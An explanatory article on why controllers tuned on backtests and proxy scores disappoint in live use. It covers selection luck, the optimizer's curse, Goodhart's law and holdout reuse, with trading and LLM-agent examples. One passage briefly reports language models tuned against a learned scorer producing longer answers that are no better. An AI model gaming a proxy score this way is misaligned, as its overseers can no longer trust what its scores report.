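# Controllers tuned on backtests and proxy scores: why good simulated results can fail in live use

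## Tuning a controller on a simulated score: the basic terms

A *controller* is a rule, policy or model that chooses actions from what it observes. A thermostat is a simple example. Others are a trading strategy, the policy that moves a robot's arm, the algorithm that sets the picture quality of a streamed video, and the component of an AI system that sets how much computing to use on a query. Designers can seldom work out the best settings by analysis alone, so they try many in a simulation or on recorded data and deploy the one with the highest score. The controller often does worse in live use than it did in these tests. The *shortfall* is the simulated score minus the score the same controller achieves live.

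### A rule with one threshold

A hypothetical saver moves her money between a share fund and cash. Each evening she compares the fund's closing price with its average over the previous 50 days. If the price is more than *k* per cent above the average, she holds the fund the next day; otherwise she holds cash. The rule has one adjustable number, the threshold *k*, which she sets using last year's prices.

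A program steps through the year's 250 or so trading days. For a given *k*, it calculates each day's average, applies the rule, records any purchase or sale at the next morning's opening price, and adds up the gains and losses. This is a *backtest*, which *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines as a historical simulation of an algorithmic investment strategy. The program is a *simulator*, a model that takes a controller's actions as input and computes their consequences. The saver's simulator does this by looking up prices, and a roboticist's does it by computing forces and collisions.

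She runs the program for *k* = 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 10, which makes 21 *trials*. A trial is one version of the controller scored once. The *search* is the whole process, human or automated, of proposing versions and keeping the best. It maximises a *proxy score*, a number that stands in for what the designer wants. The saver's proxy score is the year's return above what cash would have paid, before fees and tax. The highest score is 12 per cent, at *k* = 2.5.

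Last year is her *design window*, the period on which the search scores its trials, and practitioners call results from it *in-sample*. Suppose she had set aside the year before, and runs the winning rule on it once, after the search has ended. That year is a *holdout*, and the result is *out-of-sample*. A holdout is useful only while nothing about it reaches the search. *Leakage* occurs when a test uses information that would not have been available at the time of the decision, such as a company's revised accounts instead of the figures traders saw that day. Language models make leakage harder to rule out, because their training text may describe the months in the holdout. A system's *corpus* is everything that shaped it, including pretraining text, tuning logs and what its designers had already seen. Only a *post-corpus holdout*, whose data came into existence after the last item in the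 corpus and after the designer froze the controller, is safely outside the corpus.

A real search has far more than one threshold to set. Bailey and colleagues list entry and profit-taking thresholds, stop losses, position sizes, holding periods and the frequency of signals among the things a researcher will tune. One popular rule in their paper has two settings: own a stock whenever its average price over the last *m* days exceeds its average over the last *n* days, with *m* smaller than *n*. If both numbers can run up to 200, there are 19,900 versions to try. Software now often proposes the strategies too. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) describes a system that uses a large language model to compose trading strategies from a fixed catalogue of parts, with up to a hundred strategies in one search. The system scores each candidate on the design window alone, logs every trial,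 and reserves holdout periods of four and nine years. The log matters because, as Gencay points out, such an agent can run dozens of backtests before its operator sees any results.

### The Sharpe ratio and overfitting

A return of 12 per cent means little without knowing how wildly the account swung on the way. Finance therefore scores most strategies by the *Sharpe ratio*, the mean return in excess of the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of those returns. If μ is the mean excess return per period, σ its standard deviation and *q* the number of periods in a year, the annual figure is

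SR = (μ / σ) × √*q*.

Suppose the saver's winning rule earned a mean of 0.048 per cent a day above cash, with a daily standard deviation of 0.63 per cent. Over a year of 252 trading days, that gives a Sharpe ratio of about 1.2. Annualizing the ratio lets an investor compare a strategy that trades hourly with one that trades monthly. Bailey and colleagues caution that the standard deviation can mislead when returns are lopsided or extreme days are common. For example, a strategy that makes small gains but loses everything once a decade will have a high Sharpe ratio in the nine years before the loss.

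*Overfitting* occurs when a model fits the particular observations in its sample instead of a structure that will persist in new data. Bailey and colleagues give the example of a researcher who adds parameters to a trading system to remove specific recommendations that she knows lost money. An automated search can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose the fund closed 2.2 per cent above its average one evening last March and then fell for a week. A controller with a threshold of 2 per cent would have bought the fund the next morning, while one with a threshold of 2.5 per cent would have stayed in cash. The search rewards the higher threshold for avoiding the loss, whether the fall was an accident or reflected a lasting feature of the market. *Selection luck* is the part of a winner's score that is due to chance and does not repeat on new data. It grows with the number of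 trials, and *deflation* is the practice of raising the required score to allow for that.

### Goodhart's law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, which originated in British monetary policy. The UK authorities adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971, and Goodhart's 1975 paper, reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". He concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". According to Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart said he is better known for this "throwaway line in a speech" than for his academic articles. Most people know the law in the form the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it in 1997, which says that a measure is no longer a good measure once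 people turn it into a target.

Goodhart's original remark was a throwaway line and does not explain why the regularity collapses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four mechanisms.

- *Regressional*: whoever picks the highest score also picks the error in the score. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone, in the example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get some tall players who play badly.
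- *Extremal*: selection pushes the system to extreme values, where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so that its top readings stop predicting damage.
- *Causal*: acting on the system changes the relationship that made the score informative. A builder who puts many windmills where the wind has been strong slows the wind there.
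- *Adversarial*: another party with goals of its own exploits the score. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The regressional variant has a simple model, M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G the goal. Let goal and noise be independent and both follow normal distributions centred on zero. The best estimate of the goal for a candidate with score M is then

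M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise)).

If the goal and the noise have equal variance, a candidate that scores 10 is worth 5 on average. A higher score still goes with a higher value, but the value rises less than the score. A designer who knows the two variances can correct for the noise, which is why *Embedded Agency* says this variant seems the easiest to beat. How serious the problem is depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* also models the score as the goal plus noise, and finds only a very weak effect when the noise is normal. But if the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge merits, and the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Searching harder for a high score can then produce a worse controller.

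Researchers draw the boundaries between the variants differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models tuned against a learned scorer, gives answer length as an example of causal Goodhart. Informative answers tend to be long, so the scorer learns to score long answers higher, and selecting on its scores produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve "causal" for cases where someone intervenes in the system. They hold that selection alone, by someone who has overlooked a common cause, makes regressional or extremal effects worse. The labels are more useful for finding a mechanism than for sorting cases into four categories.

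### Selection and control

All of the saver's trials were simulated. She could run *k* = 2 after *k* = 9 and discard both without losing anything. Once she trades, she goes through the year only once, and each day's purchase affects what she can do on the next. The essay *Selection vs Control* describes this difference in general terms. A *selection* process constructs candidates and gets feedback on each, and only the one it finally outputs matters. The essay's main example is simulated annealing, a standard optimisation method. A *control* process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, steers as it goes, with partial feedback and no way to go back. The essay presents this as a loose cluster of differences and acknowledges that some cases blur it. A chess program, for example, plays each game once, move by move, but chooses every move by searching through thousands of simulated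 ones.

*Selection vs Control* observes that people also combine the two in design, very often using search to find effective controllers, for instance when they use data from a physics simulation to train a neural network to move a robot. The shortfall between simulated and live results concerns controllers found this way. The designer selects a controller by its simulated results, which are only as good as the search's model of the world, but the controller's live performance depends on the world itself.

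### Three parts of the shortfall

Let S be the score that the chosen controller got on the test data, whether those data are the design window or a holdout. Let S̄ be the average score that the same controller, now frozen, would get over many repetitions of the test on fresh data of the same kind, with the same simulator and the same metric. Let P be the value of that metric in live use. Let U be the value of what the designer wants, in the same units. Then

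S − U = (S − S̄) + (S̄ − P) + (P − U).

S̄ and P each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and the equation holds for any values. Separating the brackets is still useful because each has its own causes and remedies.

The difference S − S̄ is luck. It averages zero for a controller fixed before anyone looked at the test data, but it tends to be positive for the winner of a search, because luck helps a controller win. S̄ − P measures how unfaithful the test is, and includes the effects of simulator errors, leakage, and any change in conditions between the test and live use. P − U is the part of the score that the designer never wanted, and it comes from using the wrong measure. In the narrow sense, with live results measured on the score's own metric, the shortfall is S − P. S − U also includes the loss from choosing that metric.

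The figures below are invented. One row continues the saver's example. The other describes a robot gripper that learns in a physics simulator and whose score is the number of objects it lifts.

| | S | S̄ | P | U | Luck (S − S̄) | Unfaithful test (S̄ − P) | Wrong measure (P − U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saver's rule, % a year above cash | 12 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Robot gripper, successes per 100 grasps | 90 | 89 | 70 | 62 | 1 | 19 | 8 |

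Over many years like the last one, the saver's rule would average 5 per cent. It earns 3 per cent in live use, because her orders reach the market a little after the opening and fill at worse prices than in the simulator. Fees and tax take another 2 points, leaving 1. Most of her 11-point shortfall is due to luck, which a longer design window would have reduced. A longer window would do little for the gripper, because a simulator can run thousands of grasps in an afternoon and chance has almost averaged out of its score of 90. Real objects are more slippery than simulated ones, so the gripper lifts 19 fewer of them, and it crushes 8 of the 70 it does lift.

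A holdout test scored by the same simulator mainly checks whether a controller's good score was luck. In *MadEvolve* (2026), a language model rewrites trading strategies over many rounds, and the search keeps whichever version makes the most simulated profit on a validation set, which serves as the design window. The best validation profit so far can only rise, so its rise is not evidence that the strategies would do well on new data. The same strategies' profit on a held-out test set could have fallen as the search went on but did not, which is evidence that a long search need not overfit badly. But both profits were calculated with a model of how trades turn into profit, and *MadEvolve* acknowledges that its experiments rest on assumptions of that kind. If the model assumes better prices than a trader would get, the validation and test results can agree while both overstate what the strategy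 would earn.

The variants of Goodhart's law do not correspond one-to-one with the three brackets. Regressional selection inflates luck, but it also affects the other gaps. The saver's score ignores fees, for example, so her search does not penalize a threshold that makes her trade every few days. The extremal variant widens S̄ − P when a robot finds a posture in which the simulated physics breaks down. The same gap widens when a fund's own large orders move the price, which is the causal variant, and when rival traders learn the rule and buy ahead of it, which is the adversarial variant.

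P and U are long-run values, so a three-month live trial gives only a noisy estimate of them. Any bracketed term in the identity can also be negative. A simulator that overstates the cost of each trade lowers S̄ − P and may hide a lot of selection luck, so a live result close to the backtest does not prove that the backtest was sound.

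## Why the best of many trials overstates its own score

Luck made up 7 of the 11 points of the saver's shortfall, and it would have appeared even with a perfect simulator. Luck of this kind arises whenever somebody compares several noisy scores and keeps the highest. Suppose two strategies are both worth exactly zero, and a backtest of either one gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. Each backtest is right on average, but the higher of the two scores is +1 in three of the four equally likely cases and −1 in the fourth. The higher score therefore averages 0.5, even though the strategy that earned it is worth zero.

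### The expected maximum and the optimizer's curse

Let X₁, ..., X_N be the scores of N trials. Let μ₁, ..., μ_N be the averages that the same controllers would get over many repetitions of the test, so that every score is unbiased: E[Xᵢ] = μᵢ. The highest score is never lower than the score of trial *j*, whichever trial that is, so its average is never lower than μⱼ. This holds for the truly best trial too, and therefore

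E[max(X₁, ..., X_N)] ≥ max(μ₁, ..., μ_N).

The result is a case of Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, the average of the function is at least the function of the averages. The maximum is a convex function, so the average of the highest score is at least the highest of the trials' average scores. The two are equal only if a trial with the highest average score also gets the highest score every time.

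The designer does not receive the best true value, however. She receives the true value of the winner, μ_w, and the winner is sometimes the wrong trial. The average overstatement therefore has two parts, and neither can be negative:

E[X_w − μ_w] = (E[max Xᵢ] − max μᵢ) + (max μᵢ − E[μ_w]).

De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* that the selected model's score is optimistic in this sense. They also show that differences in true quality can only reduce the first part. If one trial is clearly better than the rest, it usually wins on merit, and luck has little effect on which trial is selected.

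Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, stated the result for decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of each of a client's options, such as different ways of developing an oil field, and recommends the one with the highest estimate. An option's true value is the figure the analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. Even if every estimate is unbiased, a client who always takes the recommended option should expect its true value to fall short of its estimate on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reprints their worked figures. With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the average shortfall is 0.85 times the standard deviation of one estimate, and with ten options it is 1.54 times.

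In another of Smith and Winkler's examples, three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages about 1.22, which is 0.22 more than the best option is worth. The analyst also picks the best option only 73 per cent of the time, so the chosen option is worth about 0.68 on average and the total disappointment is 0.54. The 2006 paper printed 0.22, which matches the overstatement before wrong picks are counted. In their 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler traced the figure to an error in their simulation model and replaced it with 0.54. Real differences between trials therefore reduce the disappointment less than the original table suggested. With true values of −2, 0 and 2, the corrected figure is 0.21 instead of 0.05.

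### How the overstatement grows with the number of trials

Suppose N independent trials have the same true value and normal noise with standard deviation σ. The winner's score then exceeds its true value by about σ × K(N) on average, where

K(N) = (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 stays below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. By luck, one trial in N exceeds the first level, Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), and one in N × e exceeds the second, where e is about 2.718. K(N) is a weighted average of the two levels, with weights set by the Euler–Mascheroni constant, γ ≈ 0.577. The constant appears because the maximum of many normal draws roughly follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for extreme values. Its peak is at the first level, its scale is the distance between the two levels,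 and its mean is γ times that distance above the peak. The formula is an approximation for large N, and its error shrinks as N grows. At N = 10 it gives 1.57, compared with 1.54 in Smith and Winkler's table.

To apply this to trading, suppose every strategy in the search has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. A Sharpe ratio measured over *y* years then has a standard error of about 1/√*y*, or 0.45 for five years. Recording returns hourly instead of daily does not reduce this error, because for a worthless strategy it depends on the number of years, not the number of returns per year. Multiplying K(N) by the standard error gives the expected score of the best of N worthless strategies.

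| Independent trials, N | K(N) | Expected best Sharpe ratio over 5 years | Years of data at which the expected best is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |

The best of 100 worthless strategies reaches 1.13 on average in a five-year backtest, whereas a single one chosen in advance would reach it in only about one backtest out of 175. K(N) grows slowly, staying below √(2 ln N), so a search of 1,000 does not overstate the score ten times as much as a search of 100. But ten trials already produce nearly half the overstatement of a thousand, so trying only a few versions does not make a designer safe.

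The argument also applies outside finance. Robotics researchers use the term "simulation optimisation bias" when a policy scores best partly because it suits the particular simulated worlds that the search happened to sample.

### Minimum backtest length

Bailey and colleagues turn the calculation round and ask how much data a search of a given size requires. If a designer wants the expected best of N worthless strategies to be no higher than some Sharpe ratio E, she needs

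y = (K(N) / E)² years.

They call this the *minimum backtest length*. In their example, a designer has five years of data and a target of 1. K(45) is 2.236, whose square is 5.0, so 45 independent trials are enough to bring the expected best up to 1. They also give an upper bound that is easier to remember, 2 ln(N) / E², but it is loose. For 45 trials it gives 7.6 years rather than 5.

At exactly the minimum backtest length, a Sharpe ratio of 1 is the average best result of a search among worthless strategies, so it is no evidence of skill. Bailey and colleagues warn that a longer backtest can also be overfit. However, their claim that a designer who goes beyond 45 trials is "almost guaranteed" to find a ratio of 1 is too strong. The chance that at least one of 45 independent worthless strategies reaches 1 is about 44 per cent, and it takes around 235 trials to raise that to 95 per cent. Koshiyama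 and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, do a similar calculation for ordinary significance tests. Ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level carry a 40 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

More data reduce the overstatement, but slowly. For equally good trials with normal noise, de la Pena and colleagues show that the part of the winner's cumulative score due to luck grows with the square root of the number of observations. The part of its average score due to luck therefore shrinks by the same factor, so a designer needs four times as much data to halve it.

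### Simulated searches and overlapping trials

In *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, Sun and Lyuu (2022) tuned a trading rule on prices with no pattern to find. They generated 800 days of prices as a random walk, in which every daily change is pure chance. The rule had four settings: the day of the month to enter the market, how long to stay in, the loss at which to get out early, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. They tried every combination on the first 400 days. The best one had a Sharpe ratio of 1.62 on those days and −1.02 on the next 400. When they ran it on 2,000 new random walks, its Sharpe ratios averaged close to zero, so the negative result was luck as well. An overfitted strategy with no skill, like this one, need not lose money before costs.

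Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, measured how much more the best score is overstated as the search grows. He simulated returns as white noise, so no strategy could have skill, and ran each search 1,000 times. The search kept the strategy whose *t*-statistic, the mean return divided by its standard error, was largest in absolute value. A strategy that always loses could therefore count as a discovery too, since a trader could do the opposite. He then tested each winner on later data not used in the selection.

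| Independent strategies tried | Winner's average *t*-statistic in the search | The same strategy on later data | Searches whose winner looked significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40.2% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

The values near 0.80 on later data are the average size of a standard normal variable, ignoring its sign, so they don't reflect skill. In the search, each tenfold increase in the number of strategies raised the winner's statistic by less than the one before (1.09, then 0.89, then 0.69). This agrees with theory, in which the winner's score grows like √(log K) for K independent strategies. The simplest version of the formula, √(2 ln 2K), overshoots at these sizes and would give 3.90 for 1,000 strategies. A finer approximation that Nikolopoulos uses gives 3.27 for 500 strategies, very close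 to the 3.26 in the simulation.

These figures assume independent trials, but few real searches consist of them. The saver's rules with thresholds of 2 and 2.5 per cent hold the same position on most days, so luck tends to help or hurt both at once. This overlap reduces the overstatement. If the two backtests in the opening example always err in the same direction, the higher score is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, and the bias disappears. With one year of data, the best of 21 independent worthless rules would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.9, and the best of five would have one of 1.16. The saver's best rule had a ratio of 1.2, which is below what luck alone would be expected to produce if her 21 thresholds amount to 21 independent trials, and about what it would produce if they amount to five.

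Nikolopoulos estimates this number from the correlations between the trials' scores. If λ₁, λ₂, ... are the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix, the effective number of trials is

K_eff = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The effective number of trials equals K, the number of trials run, when the trials are independent, and falls to 1 when they all move together. The formula for it works well in a simple case. For 500 strategies divided into five groups of near-identical copies, it gave 5.03 effective trials. The best strategy's statistic averaged 1.57, almost exactly what five independent strategies produce.

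In less tidy cases the estimate can be far too low, which makes a lucky winner look skilled. When all 500 strategies belonged to one group with a correlation of 0.8, the formula gave 1.6 effective trials and a predicted average winner of 1.01. The actual average was 2.07. Nikolopoulos also tuned 400 settings of XGBoost, a popular machine-learning method built from decision trees, on white noise. The formula gave 2.93 effective trials, but the winners averaged 2.56, about as high as the best of 50 independent strategies, and 88 per cent of them looked significant. One reason is that trading rules often act only when a forecast passes a threshold. Nearly identical forecasts can pass it on different days, so the trades are less alike than the forecasts. A designer should therefore not count her trials as fewer than she ran just because they look similar.

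### Shrinking the winner's score

The correction for regressional Goodhart also works on the winner of a search, and the mean need not be zero. Suppose that true Sharpe ratios among strategies of the kind a designer is testing follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation τ, and that the backtest adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The best estimate for a strategy with a measured score S is

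m + (S − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The formula shrinks the score towards the mean. With *m* = 0, τ = 0.3 and σ = 0.45, the weight on the measured score is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.2025) = 0.31. A measured Sharpe ratio of 1.13 then implies a true ratio of about 0.35.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments of this sort, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", and show that ranking options by the adjusted values avoids the curse. The formula does not include the number of trials because, under these assumptions, the adjusted figure is right on average for all strategies that score 1.13, and a designer who already knows a strategy's score learns nothing more about it when it wins a search.

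In this model, a larger search finds a better strategy but also overstates its score by more. With the same τ and σ, the best of 10 strategies will have a backtested Sharpe ratio of about 0.85 and a true Sharpe ratio of 0.26. For the best of 1,000, these figures rise to 1.76 and 0.54, so the overstatement roughly doubles, from 0.59 to 1.22.

Shrinkage can reverse the ranking of strategies when their backtests differ in length, but not when all the backtests are equally long. A Sharpe ratio of 1.30 over two years has a standard error of 0.71 and shrinks to 0.20. The strategy that scored 1.13 over five years is the better choice because its score is higher after shrinkage.

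The correction depends heavily on τ, and Ben-Haim asks where such probability distributions are supposed to come from. If τ is 0.15, the score of 1.13 shrinks to 0.11; if it is 0.6, to 0.72. A complete log of the search can help estimate τ. For independent trials, the variance of the logged scores is roughly τ² + σ², so a designer who knows σ can subtract σ² to estimate τ². Five-year scores with a standard deviation of 0.54, for example, point to a τ of about 0.3. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates the spread and shrinks the scores in one model. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used this approach, and so did a paper that appeared independently a year later. A designer who has saved only the winner cannot use it. The deflated Sharpe ratio instead sets a threshold for the winner that rises with the number of trials.

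### Evidence from 888 algorithms and 215 marketed strategies

Quantopian was an online platform where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 of these algorithms, each with at least six months of out-of-sample results. The backtest Sharpe ratio barely predicted out-of-sample performance, explaining less than 2.5 per cent of its variation. The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the larger the gap between its backtest and out-of-sample performance.

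The second finding, that the gap widens with the number of backtests, is stronger evidence of selection luck, because chance alone would make the first result quite likely. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, which is far larger than most real differences between strategies. If true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3, and every user had run a single five-year backtest without tuning, the backtests would still explain only about 1.3 per cent of the variation. Few datasets can show whether the gap widens with more backtests, because outsiders rarely know how many trials lie behind a strategy. But the number of backtests was not assigned at random. Users may have kept tuning strategies whose underlying idea was weak, or strategies with many settings, which may also be more fragile when markets change.

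Professional products also show a large gap between backtested and live results. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016), by Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez, examined 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and promoted to clients. "Alternative beta" is the industry's term for fixed trading rules meant to earn returns from sources other than a general rise in the market. According to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), the researchers started from a database of about 3,000 strategies and kept the unique ones with sufficient data. The backtests covered 10.7 years on average. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the strategies came from 15 banks and that the median Sharpe ratio fell from 1.20 in the backtests to 0.31 in live results from 2005 to 2015.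 The median strategy lost 73 per cent of its Sharpe ratio.

By a rough calculation, luck alone could explain that fall if a typical product were the best of around 300 independent trials. Over 10.7 years the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.31, so the drop of 0.89 is 2.9 standard errors, and K(N) reaches 2.9 at around N = 300. It would take many more trials if the versions overlapped or differed in real quality. A bank with an automated search could easily run 300 trials, and it selects again when it decides which strategies to sell. But the study has no count of the trials, so the calculation shows only that luck is a possible explanation.

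Several other causes would produce the same pattern. Live orders may fill at worse prices than the backtest assumed, and some backtests omit costs that investors pay. A backtest may contain leakage, for instance if it uses today's list of large companies to choose stocks for 2001. Markets may also have changed, since the live years include the 2008 financial crisis and other investors may have crowded into the same trades once the banks had advertised them. The live periods overlap, so one bad year can hurt many of the 215 strategies at once, and they are not 215 independent tests. On the other hand, if a bank withdrew a failing product before it had enough live data to qualify for the sample, the median live result looks better than it should.

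Neither cohort's results show how much each of these causes contributed to its gap. A bank could help separate them by rerunning each frozen strategy through its original simulator on prices from the live months. If the simulated results were much better than the live ones, the simulator would be at fault. If the two agreed, execution and omitted costs could not explain the fall, which would leave selection luck, leakage in the original backtest and a changed market as possible causes.

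## Short test periods and repeated use of the same holdout

A holdout can show that a controller was selected by luck only if it is long enough to separate a good controller from a worthless one and the designer has not already used it to choose between versions. A designer can overfit the test window by judging a controller on a period that is too short or too uniform, or by returning to the same data after every change.

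### How long a test has to be

Suppose a strategy's returns above cash have mean μ and standard deviation σ per period, with *q* periods in a year. A test of *y* years contains *qy* returns. If they are independent, their average has a standard error of σ / √(*qy*), and dividing the average by this error gives the *t*-statistic:

*t* ≈ μ√(*qy*) / σ = (μ / σ)√*q* × √*y* = SR × √*y*.

Researchers commonly treat a *t*-statistic of about 2 as the threshold for significance. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs (2 / 0.6)² years of data, or about eleven, before its *t* averages 2. Even then, its *t* will fall below 2 about half the time, because the measured ratio varies around the true one. It needs about 22 years for an 80 per cent chance of reaching 2. In a six-month test, an unrelated strategy with a true ratio of zero will outscore it 38 per cent of the time.

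Gencay faced this limit with a nine-year holdout. A strategy needs a Sharpe ratio of about 0.67 over nine years to reach a *t* of 2. A time-series momentum strategy, which holds assets whose prices have been rising, returned 55 per cent in that time. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.49 and its *t* only about 1.5, even though momentum is among the best-documented effects in finance. A portfolio with random weights had a slightly higher ratio, 0.55.

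A designer can shorten the wait by making more independent bets. Four unrelated strategies with ratios of 0.6 each have a combined ratio of 1.2 and need less than three years. A high-frequency trading firm that reaches a ratio of 7 through many small trades needs about a month.

### Hidden trials in the choice of dates and assets

The start date and the assets are settings too, even when no program tunes them. Suppose a designer tests one worthless strategy on five years of prices, split into ten separate half-years, and reports the best one. With a standard error of about 1.4 for each half-year, the best of the ten Sharpe ratios averages about 2.2. If she also picks the best of ten unrelated stocks, she is choosing among a hundred combinations, and the average rises to about 3.5, although her log would list only one trial.

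Researchers can add trials without acting in bad faith. A designer may extend a disappointing test to collect more data and stop when the result recovers. Several research groups may each test one period, and only those with good results may publish. Someone who checks a live result every week and stops once *t* passes 2 also adds trials, unless she uses a test that stays valid under continuous inspection.

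*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compiles the test periods of published trading agents built on large language models. The last column below adds the Sharpe ratio that a single series of returns would need to reach a *t* of 2.

| Trading agent | Test period | Stocks | Sharpe ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TradingAgents | 3 months | 3 | 4.0 |
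| FinMem | 6 months | 5 | 2.8 |
| FinAgent | 6 months | 6 | 2.8 |
| FinCon | 8 months | 8 | 2.4 |
| TradExpert | 1 year | 30 | 2.0 |
| MarketSenseAI | 15 months | 100 | 1.8 |
| MarketSenseAI 2.0 | 2 years | 100 | 1.4 |

FinMem, an agent that keeps a layered memory of past market information, had a reported Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. That corresponds to a *t*-statistic of about 1.9, before adjusting for the choice of stock or dates.

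### Retesting two trading agents over twenty years

Li and colleagues used their backtesting framework, FINSABER, to rerun FinMem and FinAgent, both of which have public code. They began with the original six months and four of the original stocks (Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft). FinMem's Sharpe ratio on Tesla was 0.93 with the language model GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o. One of the two agents had the highest Sharpe ratio on Tesla and on Netflix, while conventional forecasting models led on Amazon and Microsoft. These rankings are unreliable because the standard errors are about 1.4. The comparison also slightly favours the conventional strategies, because there were twelve of them and the best of twelve is likely to have benefited from luck.

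Even a strategy with nothing to tune can have very different results over six months than over many years. Buying and holding Netflix had a Sharpe ratio of 1.33 in the six-month window, compared with −0.46 for Amazon. When Li and colleagues extended the test to 2004–2024, or to the part of that period when each share was traded, the ratios were 0.62 for Netflix and 0.55 for Amazon.

The agents' advantage mostly disappeared over the longer period. On Tesla, FinMem's ratio of 0.64 was almost the same as the 0.63 from buying and holding, although both agents earned higher annual returns. On Netflix, FinMem's ratio was 0.29, compared with 0.62 for buying and holding. On Amazon and Microsoft, buying and holding or another conventional strategy also matched or beat the agents.

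These four companies are famous because they did well, so a test on them alone still favours strategies that buy. Li and colleagues therefore used fixed rules to choose stocks in each period from the companies then in the S&P 500, including those later delisted. One rule picked five at random, another picked recent winners, a third picked the least volatile, and a fourth used a language-model agent. Over the two decades, each rule selected between 63 and 91 different stocks. With random selection, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.32 for buying and holding, 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. With recent winners, the figures were 0.38, 0.10 and 0.03. FinAgent earned the highest annual return on the recent winners, 14 per cent, but with far larger swings than most other strategies.

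In paired tests under the first three selection rules, buying and holding beat both agents, with *p*-values of 0.012 or lower. These are probably too small if the tests treat stocks from the same year as independent, since most shares rise and fall together. The direction of the result is still hard to dismiss, because any leakage from the language models' training text would have helped the agents, and they still did worse. But the study covers two agent designs running on GPT-4o models, so it is weak evidence about agents built on newer models. It also does not show how much of the original advantage came from lucky dates and how much from the choice of stocks.

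The market phase can decide the ranking as well. Li and colleagues label a year "bull" if the S&P 500 rose by at least 20 per cent, "bear" if it fell by at least 20 per cent, and "sideways" otherwise. Buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61 in bull years, which no active strategy beat, and −0.28 in bear years. ARIMA, a standard forecasting model, had a positive ratio in all three phases. Buying and holding would therefore rank above ARIMA in a test confined to bull years and below it in one confined to bear years. Twenty years contain few examples of each phase. By this definition, 2008 was the only bear year between 2004 and 2023, because the index fell by slightly less than 20 per cent in 2022. The bear-market ranking would come from a single crisis, however many stocks and trading days the test included.

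Even a long test window does not guarantee that the future will look like the past. Li and colleagues cite research on pairs trading, in which traders bet that two shares that usually move together will converge again after drifting apart. Gatev, Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst tested the strategy on 40 years of daily prices. Do and Faff later extended the data to 48 years and found that the strategy's profitability had declined. Walk-forward testing, which moves the test window through time, can reveal such a decline.

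### How a holdout result shapes the next version

Many designers at least keep the test period later than the training period. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, found such a split in 50 of 80 systems. But the split protects a result only the first time the designer looks at it. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) gives an example from a project to recognise songs in live recordings.

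1. The developer scores a first version on the holdout recordings. The evaluation report shows that the program often confuses the song "So Ready" with "Arrow".
2. The developer listens to both songs, adds a feature that measures rhythm, and changes a threshold.
3. The developer scores the second version on the same recordings and keeps the changes if the score has improved.
4. The new report lists the remaining errors, and the cycle starts again.

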